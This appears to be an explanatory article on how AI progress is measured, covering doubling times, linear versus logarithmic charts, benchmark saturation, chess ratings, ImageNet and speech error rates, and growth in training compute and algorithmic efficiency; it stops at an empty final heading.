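# Measuring exponential progress in AI since 2000, and why it is hard to see from one year to the next

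## What does it mean for AI progress to be exponential?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of building computer systems for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising images, proving theorems or writing software. Researchers track its progress over time by measuring scores on standard tests, the computing power and money that go into each new system, and the length of the tasks that systems can finish. Several of these measures have grown exponentially, meaning they have multiplied by roughly the same factor in each equal period.

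In everyday speech, "exponential" often just means "fast". In the strict sense, it applies only to a number measured over time, so the claim that AI is progressing exponentially is incomplete unless it specifies which number.

### The growth formula

A quantity x that grows exponentially follows the formula

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

Here x0 is the starting value, t is the time since the start, and d is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. After one doubling time, the exponent is 1 and the quantity is 2 · x0. It is 4 · x0 after two doubling times and 8 · x0 after three. Linear growth, by contrast, adds the same amount in each period.

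Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially, with a doubling time of 35 years. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, estimates in its continually updated *Trends in AI* that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years, which is slow compared with most of the other series.

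Setting t to one year turns a doubling time into a yearly growth factor. With a doubling time of 7 months, a year contains 12/7 = 1.71 doublings, and 2^1.71 is about 3.3. Three years contain 5.14 doublings, which gives a factor of 35. The reverse conversion divides the logarithm of 2 by the logarithm of the yearly factor, which gives the doubling time in years. Growth of 5 times a year therefore means a doubling every 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. Some authors prefer orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and would write growth of 5 times a year as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

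| Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Growth in one year | Growth in three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 times | 8 times |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3 times | 35 times |
| 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 times | about 330 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.3 | 10 times | about 1,000 times |

Two of these rows come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is predicted to complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and at 131 days for the models since 2023.

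Small differences in doubling time become large differences in growth after a few years. METR's "7 months" is rounded from 196 days, which is closer to six and a half months. Over three years, doubling every 196 days gives growth of 48 times, while doubling every 7 months gives 35 times. The confidence interval around the 131-day estimate, the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 107 to 161 days. Over three years, that range corresponds to growth of anywhere from about 1,200 times down to about 110 times.

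### The same series on two kinds of axis

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal ratios on a logarithmic one. On a logarithmic axis, the step from 1 to 10 therefore takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles ten times, and the logarithmic axis covers exactly that range in 10 centimetres, each doubling takes up 1 centimetre.

| Doublings so far | Value | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
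| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 cm | 0 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 cm | 2 cm |
| 4 | 16 | 0.16 cm | 4 cm |
| 6 | 64 | 0.6 cm | 6 cm |
| 8 | 256 | 2.5 cm | 8 cm |
| 9 | 512 | 5 cm | 9 cm |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

On the linear axis, the first six doublings look almost flat and then the line seems to take off, even though the growth rate never changed. If the chart had ended after eight doublings, with the axis fitted to 256, the line would have seemed to take off two doublings earlier. The position of the bend depends on where the chart ends, so it doesn't show that anything happened at that point.

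The same numbers make a straight line on the logarithmic axis, because the logarithm turns multiplication into addition: log2 x(t) = log2 x0 + t/d. Each doubling adds the same height, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. MathBench's *Why does log-transformation unbend the plot of exponential growth?*, a University of Maryland teaching page, illustrates this with bacteria, which add one cell in the first step, two in the second and four in the third.

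This makes the logarithmic axis better for checking whether growth is exponential. Growth is faster than exponential if the line bends upwards, and slower if it bends downwards. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's explainer for policymakers, shows METR's series on both axes, and the steeper growth that seems to begin in 2024 is easier to see on the logarithmic one. But the logarithmic axis hides absolute size. In the table above, the first centimetre represents a gain of 1 and the last a gain of 512.

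A straight stretch on a logarithmic chart may also be the start of an S-curve, the path that growth with a ceiling often follows. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off, and it is hard to tell the two apart from the early part alone. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data. METR objects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that when only the early part of an S-curve is available, tiny differences in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

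### Inputs and outputs

Some of the series measure what developers put into AI, and others measure what the finished systems can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, names computing power, algorithmic techniques and data as the key inputs, all of which cost money.

Computing power is the easiest to count. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and for leading language models it has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. The cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Together these give a factor of 5.2, close to the growth in compute itself. The figures cover different periods, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that most of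 the growth has come from higher spending and less from better chips. Consistent with this, Anthropic, a leading developer, spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Algorithms are harder to count, so researchers measure algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found that the compute needed falls by a factor of about six each year. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate of three, with a possible range of two to six. Efficiency is hard to measure partly because researchers can only infer this input from outputs. They must establish that two models perform equally well before they can compare how much compute each one needed.

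By progress, most people mean the outputs, which may not grow exponentially even when the inputs do. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* discusses a chart of one model's accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. Accuracy rises along a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. Forethought interprets this as severely diminishing returns. If compute grows by a constant factor each year and this kind of relationship holds, accuracy rises by the same number of points each year, which is linear growth.

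But points on a test are only one way to express an output. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into a single scale, and the best score on it has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI cautions that other quantities of interest may not be linear in the index. When the index was launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year are 2.8 doublings, or growth of about 7 times a year, almost exactly what a doubling time of 131 days implies. The same progress can therefore be linear on one scale and exponential on another without either measurement being wrong, and researchers disagree about which scale better reflects what matters.

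### Benchmarks, saturation and the frontier

Most output data come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. HumanEval, for example, is a set of short programming problems, and a model's score is the share of problems for which its code passes the tests. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare scores from different years.

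That works until the best systems get nearly everything right. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark allows in practice. If the scores are bunched together well below that level, the benchmark is stagnant, and a better kind of model may spread them out again. If a saturated benchmark was a valid test of some task, saturation can mean that AI has mastered the task, not that the benchmark has failed.

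Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1. They divide the score gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap, call the result R, and define the index as exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its uncertainty. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which they class as high or very high saturation. Of the benchmarks in the full set that were less than two years old, 43% already counted as saturated. Epoch AI similarly finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

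The figure of 29 depends a good deal on how uncertainty is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n questions as if it had only the square root of n. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 88%. Their rule counts the 400 questions as 20 and gives a saturation index of 0.84, which is classed as highly saturated. Counting all 400 would give 0.03. When they counted every question across their whole sample, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The index also treats the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can be rated as saturated when models cluster at a low score. "Roughly half" is therefore a loose estimate, though the ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable.

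A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines it more strictly as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months (quoted in *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* itself includes any system no more than a year behind the best. Under either definition, a model eventually loses its frontier status as better ones are released. A trend line for the frontier therefore connects a succession of different models, each among the leaders when it was released, rather than tracking one system as it improves.

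### Why a percentage cannot grow exponentially

Benchmark scores are usually percentages, so they cannot grow exponentially for long, however much the systems improve. A score of 5% can double only 4.3 times before it reaches 100%. A score of 1% can double 6.6 times, which would take less than four years at one doubling every seven months.

The ceiling also distorts scores well before any model reaches it. Ho and colleagues point out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%, just as a bad model and a far worse one both score 0%. The score registers improvement only between these extremes, and it follows an S-curve from one to the other. If a model's ability, relative to the difficulty of the benchmark, rises by the same amount every year, a standard S-curve can give yearly scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that progress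 started slowly, sped up for two years and then slowed, even though ability improved at a constant rate.

One partial remedy is to look at the odds of success, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which have no upper limit. In the same example the odds go from about 0.02 to 0.14, 1, 7.4 and 55, multiplying by 7.4 at every step, so they grow exponentially. But near the top, the estimate depends on very few questions. On a test of 400 questions, a score of 98% leaves eight wrong answers, and a couple of mistakes in the answer key would be enough to spoil the estimate.

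A claim of lasting exponential progress thus needs a quantity without a ceiling. This is easy to find for inputs, since operations and dollars can keep rising as long as someone pays. For outputs, researchers have to devise one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measures tasks by the time they take a human expert, partly because benchmarks were saturating ever more quickly. On that scale, the frontier rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, a factor of 3,300. To show the same growth, a percentage score would have had to start at 0.03%, and a benchmark would need more than 3,000 questions to register a score that low.

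Even a measure in hours, which has no upper limit, depends on a collection of tasks that does. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, so measurement is again limited, this time by a shortage of tasks long enough to test the best models. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on which quantity is measured and how. The questions are which quantities have grown by a constant factor, for how long, and why so many people who follow AI closely do not notice.

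## What did benchmarks show between 2000 and 2019?

Between 2000 and 2019, each branch of AI had its own tests, and nobody had a single measure of progress across the field. Attempts to combine many benchmarks into one scale came later. Chess programs improved at a nearly steady rate for decades, image recognition improved quickly for seven years, and speech recognition stalled and then began improving again. Models neared the maximum scores on the language tests of 2018 and 2019 almost as soon as the tests appeared.

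### Chess ratings

Computer chess has the longest series. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, known as SSDF, has ranked chess programs since 1984 by playing them against one another. Each program gets an Elo rating, a number calculated from game results so that the gap between two ratings predicts the score between the two players. For a gap of D points, the stronger player's odds are

odds = 10^(D/400)

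The odds here are the stronger player's expected score divided by its opponent's, with a draw counting as half a point for each side. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, or 91% of the total score, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale. If the best program gains the same number of Elo points every year, its rating rises in a straight line on an ordinary chart, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

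Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades. A 50-point lead gives odds of 10^(50/400), or about 1.33 to 1, so the best program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grew by about a third each year and doubled about every 2.4 years. After ten years at that pace, the best program would have odds of about 18 to 1 against the best program from the start of the decade.

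The Swedish SSDF lists give a similar rate for the 2000s and 2010s. Deep Fritz 7.0 led in December 2002 with 2755 points, according to ChessBase's *Fritz tops the computer ratings*, and Stockfish 10 led in July 2019 with 3529. That is 774 points in 16.6 years, or 47 a year. But SSDF has shifted the whole list several times. The Chess Programming Wiki records a cut of 100 points in 2000, made because the top ratings had become too high compared with human ratings. A chart that spans such a cut without correcting for it understates progress.

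The gains were not perfectly even. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump between 1984 and 2018 worth ten years of ordinary progress, but it did find one in 2008 worth four years. SSDF had moved to faster computers just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that kept the same hardware also jumped that year, so the program accounts for part of the gain. Grace saw no progress in the ratings between that jump and 2013, but the stall was temporary, and by 2019 the long-run average was back near 50 points a year.

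Grace attributes about half of the gain to faster hardware but calls the estimates very noisy. A rough calculation gives a similar share. Chess forum users estimate that doubling processor speed adds about 60 points, so a doubling every two years would account for 30 of the 50 points gained each year.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give computing a much larger role. In their data for 1957 to 2019, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more points, and computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings. But programmers were also improving the software during those years, so an analysis of computing power alone will overstate the effect of hardware.

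A cleaner method is to play an old program against a new one and vary how much thinking time each gets. The LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Over that period, a good desktop processor became about eight times as fast at running Stockfish. Hardware accounted for 30–50% of the gain and better algorithms for the rest. The share due to algorithms grows with the length of time compared, because each further increase in computing adds fewer points.

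Thompson and colleagues conclude that chess needed exponential growth in computing to get linear gains in performance, which is true when performance is measured in Elo points. When it is measured in odds, performance also grew exponentially, by 24% a year, while computing grew by 38% a year.

The Swedish series has flattened since 2019. *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31* (Sandin, 2023) described the top of the list as "extremely congested", with the leader at 3586. Stockfish 10's rating on the same processor had fallen from 3529 to 3502 as SSDF added games and recalculated the ratings. Relative to Stockfish 10, the best program had gained 84 points in four and a half years, or 19 a year. The gain was small partly because SSDF was still running most of the leading programs on the processor it had used in 2019. The ratings also no longer correspond to a human scale. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess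 programs, calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because no realistic human scale exists at superhuman strength. In November 2026 he fixed his scale by setting Stockfish 19 at 3905, so his ratings are not directly comparable with SSDF's.

### ImageNet: accuracy or error?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 its organisers ran a yearly contest in which programs had to name the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

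*Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists the winning error for every year. The table uses these figures except for 2010, where it uses the more exact 28.2% from AI Impacts. The last two columns describe the same change in two ways.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Fall in error from the year before |
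| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 28.2% | 71.8% | | |
| 2011 | 26% | 74% | 2 | 8% |
| 2012 | 16% | 84% | 10 | 38% |
| 2013 | 12% | 88% | 4 | 25% |
| 2014 | 7% | 93% | 5 | 42% |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 3.4 | 49% |
| 2016 | 3% | 97% | 0.6 | 17% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 97.75% | 0.75 | 25% |

On a chart of accuracy, progress seems to be almost over by 2016. A chart of the error shows much less of a slowdown. The error fell by a factor of 12.5 in seven years, halving every 1.9 years on average, or falling by an average of 30% a year.

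The yearly fall was only roughly constant, ranging from 8% to 49%, but the winning error was never more than a third above or below the path that a steady fall of 30% a year would have produced. In a harder task from the same organisers, programs also had to draw a box around the object. The winning error on that task fell from 43% in 2011 to 6.2% in 2017, halving every 2.1 years.

Sarah Constantin (2017) reconsidered her earlier claim that progress in image recognition was slowing, which she had based on accuracy rising by fewer points each year. Readers persuaded her that the negative logarithm of the error was a better measure because, unlike accuracy, it has no ceiling. She plotted six image recognition datasets this way. All except perhaps MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, showed an upward trend, and some of the lines were clearly straight. She compared the result to chess, where Elo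 is also roughly logarithmic in the share of games won.

The choice between the two charts depends on the consequences of the errors. Someone who has to correct every mislabelled photograph has half as much work when the error falls from 4% to 2%, the same relative saving as when it falls from 28% to 14%. Grace makes a similar point about machine translation, where one more point of accuracy arguably matters much more above 90% than around 30%. For someone who only wants to know how many more photographs a program now gets right, the improvement from 4% to 2% is small. Like the odds of success, the logarithm of the error becomes unreliable when accuracy is close to 100%, because a few wrong labels in the test data can distort it.

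The average also hides how much of the progress depended on one team in 2012. SuperVision, whose neural network became known as AlexNet, had an error of 16.4%, or 15.3% with extra training data. The next team had 26.2%, according to ImageNet's results page for 2012. Without SuperVision, the winning error would have been no better than in 2011. The method was old. In an email that Grace quotes, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of such networks, attributed the success to a very efficient implementation on graphics processors, which let the team train a model in about a week on a single machine and try many variations. Other teams took up neural networks, and the number of entries grew from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016.

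By 2015 the winning program in the ImageNet contest had a lower error rate than the better of two people who had taken the test, who got 5.1% wrong. When the contest ended in 2017, programs had little room left to improve at naming objects, but they were further behind on other visual tasks. In the contest's detection task, which required programs to find every object of 200 kinds, the winner's average precision rose from 23% in 2013 to 73% in 2017.

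### Speech recognition: a trend that stalled

Researchers measure speech recognition by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers, became a standard test because people in conversation mumble and interrupt themselves, which makes them much harder to transcribe than newsreaders.

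Roger Moore, a speech researcher, argued in 2012 that the error rate for conversational speech was levelling off at somewhere between 20% and 50%. The computer scientist Ernest Davis saw the same pattern in most language and vision tasks, where the best software tended to get stuck well below human ability. Grace, who reports both views, concluded at the end of 2013 that many areas of machine learning showed steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

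The speech recognition methods of the time gave good reason for pessimism. In two studies of news broadcasts, the word error rate fell by a fixed number of percentage points each time the training data grew by a fixed factor. Moore extrapolated these trends in 2003 and estimated that eliminating errors entirely would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours (more than 1,100 years) of recorded speech.

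Error rates fell further with a different method. In 2011 researchers at Microsoft put a deep neural network at the core of their system, and the word error rate on a set of telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. Microsoft reported 5.9% on Switchboard in 2016, about the same as professional transcribers, and 5.1% in 2017. These figures come from different recordings, and Moore's range included conversations harder than Switchboard, so they do not give a reliable halving time. But they rule out a floor of 20% for this kind of speech, and the 2011 result had already done so a year before Moore described the levelling off.

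Moore had described the data accurately. The mistake was to treat the limits of one family of methods as the limits of the task, and nobody could have distinguished the two from a chart of error rates. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and expect a steady fall in error to continue, when the next method may not arrive on time. AI Impacts later warned in *Trends in algorithmic progress* that nobody had updated Grace's findings since 2013 and that machine learning had generally sped up. Switchboard was no longer much use for measuring progress once systems made about as many mistakes as people.

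### GLUE and SuperGLUE

By 2018, language models could learn from large amounts of ordinary text and then adapt to many tasks. GLUE, a benchmark released that April, tested them on nine English comprehension tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models overtook its human score about 14 months later, by which time its designers had released a harder successor, SuperGLUE (May 2019).

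Kiela, Thrush and colleagues (2023), in *Plotting Progress in AI*, compared how quickly models used up these tests and others. Because the tests have different scoring rules, they put every result on a common scale:

scaled score = (model − human) / |starting score − human|

On the chart, −1 is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and 0 is the human score. If a benchmark starts at 70 and people score 90, a model that scores 85 is plotted at −0.25 because it has closed three quarters of the gap. An earlier version of the chart, from 2021, became a popular illustration of accelerating AI. Its lines for older tests such as Switchboard took many years to reach zero, while those for the newest language tests rose almost vertically.

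Kiela and colleagues write that GLUE was saturated within a year and SuperGLUE "even faster". This is true of SuperGLUE only if coming close to the human score counts as saturation. Google's T5 model came within one point of that score in October 2019, five months after the benchmark's release. But no model passed it until January 2021, 20 months after the release, and by that standard SuperGLUE lasted longer than GLUE. The curves for the newer benchmarks in the 2023 charts are slightly less steep, so they don't show a continued speed-up either. Kiela and colleagues attribute this partly to harder tests and partly to a rule change that gave models few or no worked examples.

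The large contrast between the older tests and the language tests remains after these corrections, but it is hard to turn into a growth rate. How long a benchmark lasts depends on how hard its designers made it for existing models. GLUE also arrived just as a new kind of model was becoming available, and a single model of that kind could improve its scores on all nine tasks at once. A score of 0 on the scale means that a model matches the average score of the people who took that particular test, not that it understands language as well as a person.

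Both tests are now too easy to show differences between the leading models, as are several of their replacements. In 2023, Kiela and colleagues already considered HellaSwag, a once very difficult test of everyday common sense, essentially solved. Models still scored well below people on only one of the benchmarks they charted, BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of especially difficult tasks.

### How often do records jump?

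Four well-known tests are a small sample, and a biased one, because people remember the benchmarks where something dramatic happened. In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) used a much broader sample of 1,552 improvements to the best known result on 435 machine learning benchmarks, up to November 2021. They first studied speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible, because its long lists of records made patterns easier to find.

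They converted each benchmark result into the logarithm of its odds, which has no ceiling. Even on that scale, successive records tended to bring smaller gains. In their fitted model, the typical size of the t-th improvement is proportional to t^(−0.57), so the tenth is about a quarter as large as the first. They tested the model by hiding the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks and predicting it from the earlier ones. The typical error was 17%, compared with 24% for a forecast of no improvement.

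With an exponent above −1, the gains shrink slowly enough to add up without limit, and Erdil and Sevilla found no sign that the benchmarks were close to their best possible scores. But the time between records was roughly constant or grew slowly. When gains shrink and records come no faster, the logarithm of the odds rises more and more slowly, so the odds grow more slowly than exponentially. On this evidence, progress was worse on the typical benchmark than on ImageNet, where the odds of a right answer grew by about 50% a year for seven years.

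The data points are too few to determine the long-run shape of progress. No benchmark had more than 13 improvements, and a model in which gains shrink exponentially, so that performance approaches a ceiling, predicted the hidden results almost as well. Progress on one benchmark can also slow while the field as a whole does not, if researchers move on to harder tests.

According to the study, a sudden improvement ten times as large as the recent ones should occur about once in every 50 records, so a sample of this size would contain around 30. Even AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was smaller than that, with a gain in log-odds about five times that of the year before. A single benchmark seldom has more than a dozen records before people abandon it, so someone who follows just one will probably never see a tenfold jump.

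## How fast have computing power and algorithms grown?

Training compute gives the longest unbroken data series in AI because the same unit applies to a program from 1959 and a model from 2025. It doubled about every 20 months until around 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. Algorithms have improved too, but estimates of how fast vary widely.

### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish the number of operations, so researchers work it out from other details. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, used two methods. The first counts the operations for one training example and multiplies by the number of examples:

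compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the data

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The factor of 3 covers both steps of training, which are processing the example and then working backwards through the network to correct it. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first. AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet contest, needed 0.75 billion multiply-adds per photograph and went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times, for a total of just under 5 × 10^17 operations.

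The second method multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the utilization, which is the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. AlexNet ran for five to six days on two graphics processors, each capable of 1.58 × 10^12 operations a second. With OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% utilization, the result is 5.0 × 10^17 operations, almost the same as before.

The first method has a shortcut for language models. Each parameter (an adjustable number in the network) takes part in about one multiply-add for each token (a word or piece of a word), so training compute is proportional to parameters × tokens. The total is about 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. Epoch AI lists it at 3.1 × 10^23.

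OpenAI aimed for its estimates of training compute to be right within a factor of 2 to 3 for systems since 2012, and within a factor of 10 for older ones. When compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 moves a model by only about eight months along the trend. Errors change the measured growth rate only if they tend to get larger or smaller over time. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) counts only the final training run, because papers often don't report the trial runs that came before it.

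### From 3.4 months to about six

Amodei and Hernandez examined 15 well-known systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They found that it grew 300,000-fold in the roughly five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. OpenAI later added older systems, starting with the perceptron of 1959, and found that training compute had doubled about every two years up to 2012. This roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

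Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 AI systems from 1952 to 2022, choosing them mainly for their citations, historical importance or record results. The computing power used to train these systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards. At those rates, it grew 64-fold between 2000 and 2010 and about a millionfold in the next ten years.

Epoch AI, where several of the same researchers continued the work, now has data on 428 notable models from 2010 to September 2025. It estimates that compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year. At that rate, compute grows by a factor of 4.4^7, or about 32,000, in seven years, and by 32,000 × 32,000, or about a billion, in 14 years.

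Individual models show a similar rate. The largest 2010 training run on the list, for a language model from Johns Hopkins University, took 5.4 × 10^16 operations. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is a nine-billion-fold increase in just under 15 years, or a factor of 4.7 a year.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
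| OpenAI | 15 well-known systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5 times | 21 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 98 milestone systems | 2010–2022 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–2025 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at each date | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |

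The billionfold figure is much less certain than the yearly rate. Alongside its headline figure, Epoch AI publishes a regression that estimates growth at 4.7 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4.3 to 5.2. Over 14 years, that rate compounds to a 2.6-billionfold increase, with an interval of 0.7 billion to 11 billion.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated doubling time depends most on the period measured. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the years OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months. OpenAI had measured those years correctly, but growth was unusually fast in them.

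A few enormous training runs explain much of that speed. DeepMind's AlphaGo programs used far more compute than anything else of their time, mostly to simulate games. Compute growth therefore looks fast in a series that ends with them and stalled in one that starts with them. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov compared AlphaGo Zero with GPT-3, found that compute had grown by a factor of only 1.5 in three years, and argued that growth had stopped.

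Sevilla and colleagues treated the largest systems as a separate trend that began in late 2015, with compute doubling about every 10 months, though they were not confident in the distinction. Epoch AI used a simpler method in 2024, tracking models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they were released. Compute for these models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year after 2018 excluding two AlphaGo programs, or 3.3 including them.

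Estimates of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero differ by a factor of about 200. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero implies about 1.4 × 10^23 operations for the latter, but Epoch AI's current list gives 6.5 × 10^20, with no explanation for the difference. With the lower figure, compute grew only about 1,400-fold between the two systems, doubling every 5.9 months. OpenAI fitted its 3.4-month doubling time to all 15 systems, so the lower figure doesn't overturn that rate by itself, but it does make the 300,000-fold increase a weak basis for any argument.

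The measured growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between 2017 and 2024, about twice the rate for AI as a whole. Language models started small and caught up with the largest systems around 2020. Since then, compute for the ten largest language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year.

Growth of four to five times a year is therefore a reasonable summary of the years up to 2025. The evidence for 2026 is thin because developers now disclose little about their largest models. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, although the model was more than a year old.

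### How much have better algorithms saved?

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown estimated algorithmic progress by tracking the least compute needed to reach a fixed level of accuracy. In 2019 a network could match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet with 44 times less compute than AlexNet had used in 2012, so the compute needed fell by a factor of 1.7 a year. Over the same seven years, a doubling of chip performance every two years would have cut the cost by a factor of 11.

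*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In other words, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The estimate is based on more than 200 results on how well language models predict text. Progress was harder to estimate here than for ImageNet because compute and algorithms improved together, so a statistical model has to separate their effects.

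Ho and colleagues tried to get around this problem in their work on combining benchmarks, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's capability score C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The value of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models. Models in the same generation share their algorithms and data, so the differences in score should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Fixing k at this value gives b for every model, and b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

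The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times a year. A rate of 1 would mean that better algorithms have saved no compute, while a rate of 50 would mean that they have mattered far more than growth in compute. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which appears in an exponent and is estimated from only four models in each generation. The first two generations of Llama gave central estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 20. Ho and colleagues found the last figure suspicious but had no strong reason to exclude it.

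All these estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this assumption. Earlier work implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In tests on small models, the main innovations of those years accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

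Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest by comparing models at different scales. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, improves faster with compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, so its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small scale, and beyond it the old one needs 11 tenfold increases in compute for every 10 that the new one needs. After 5 tenfold increases, the new design needs about a third as much compute as the old one would to reach the same performance. After 10, it needs a tenth as much, even though neither algorithm has changed. When the researchers included such effects, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

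If this is right, part of the growth in algorithmic efficiency comes from the growth of compute and would slow down with it. It would also mean that people who train small models have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline rates imply. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their rate may depend on scale, but did not have enough data to test this.

Researchers often multiply the two rates to estimate growth in "effective compute". If compute grows 5-fold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. But this estimate combines the uncertainty of both rates, and if the efficiency gains depend on scale, it counts some of the effect of compute as algorithmic progress.

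### What an exponential input buys

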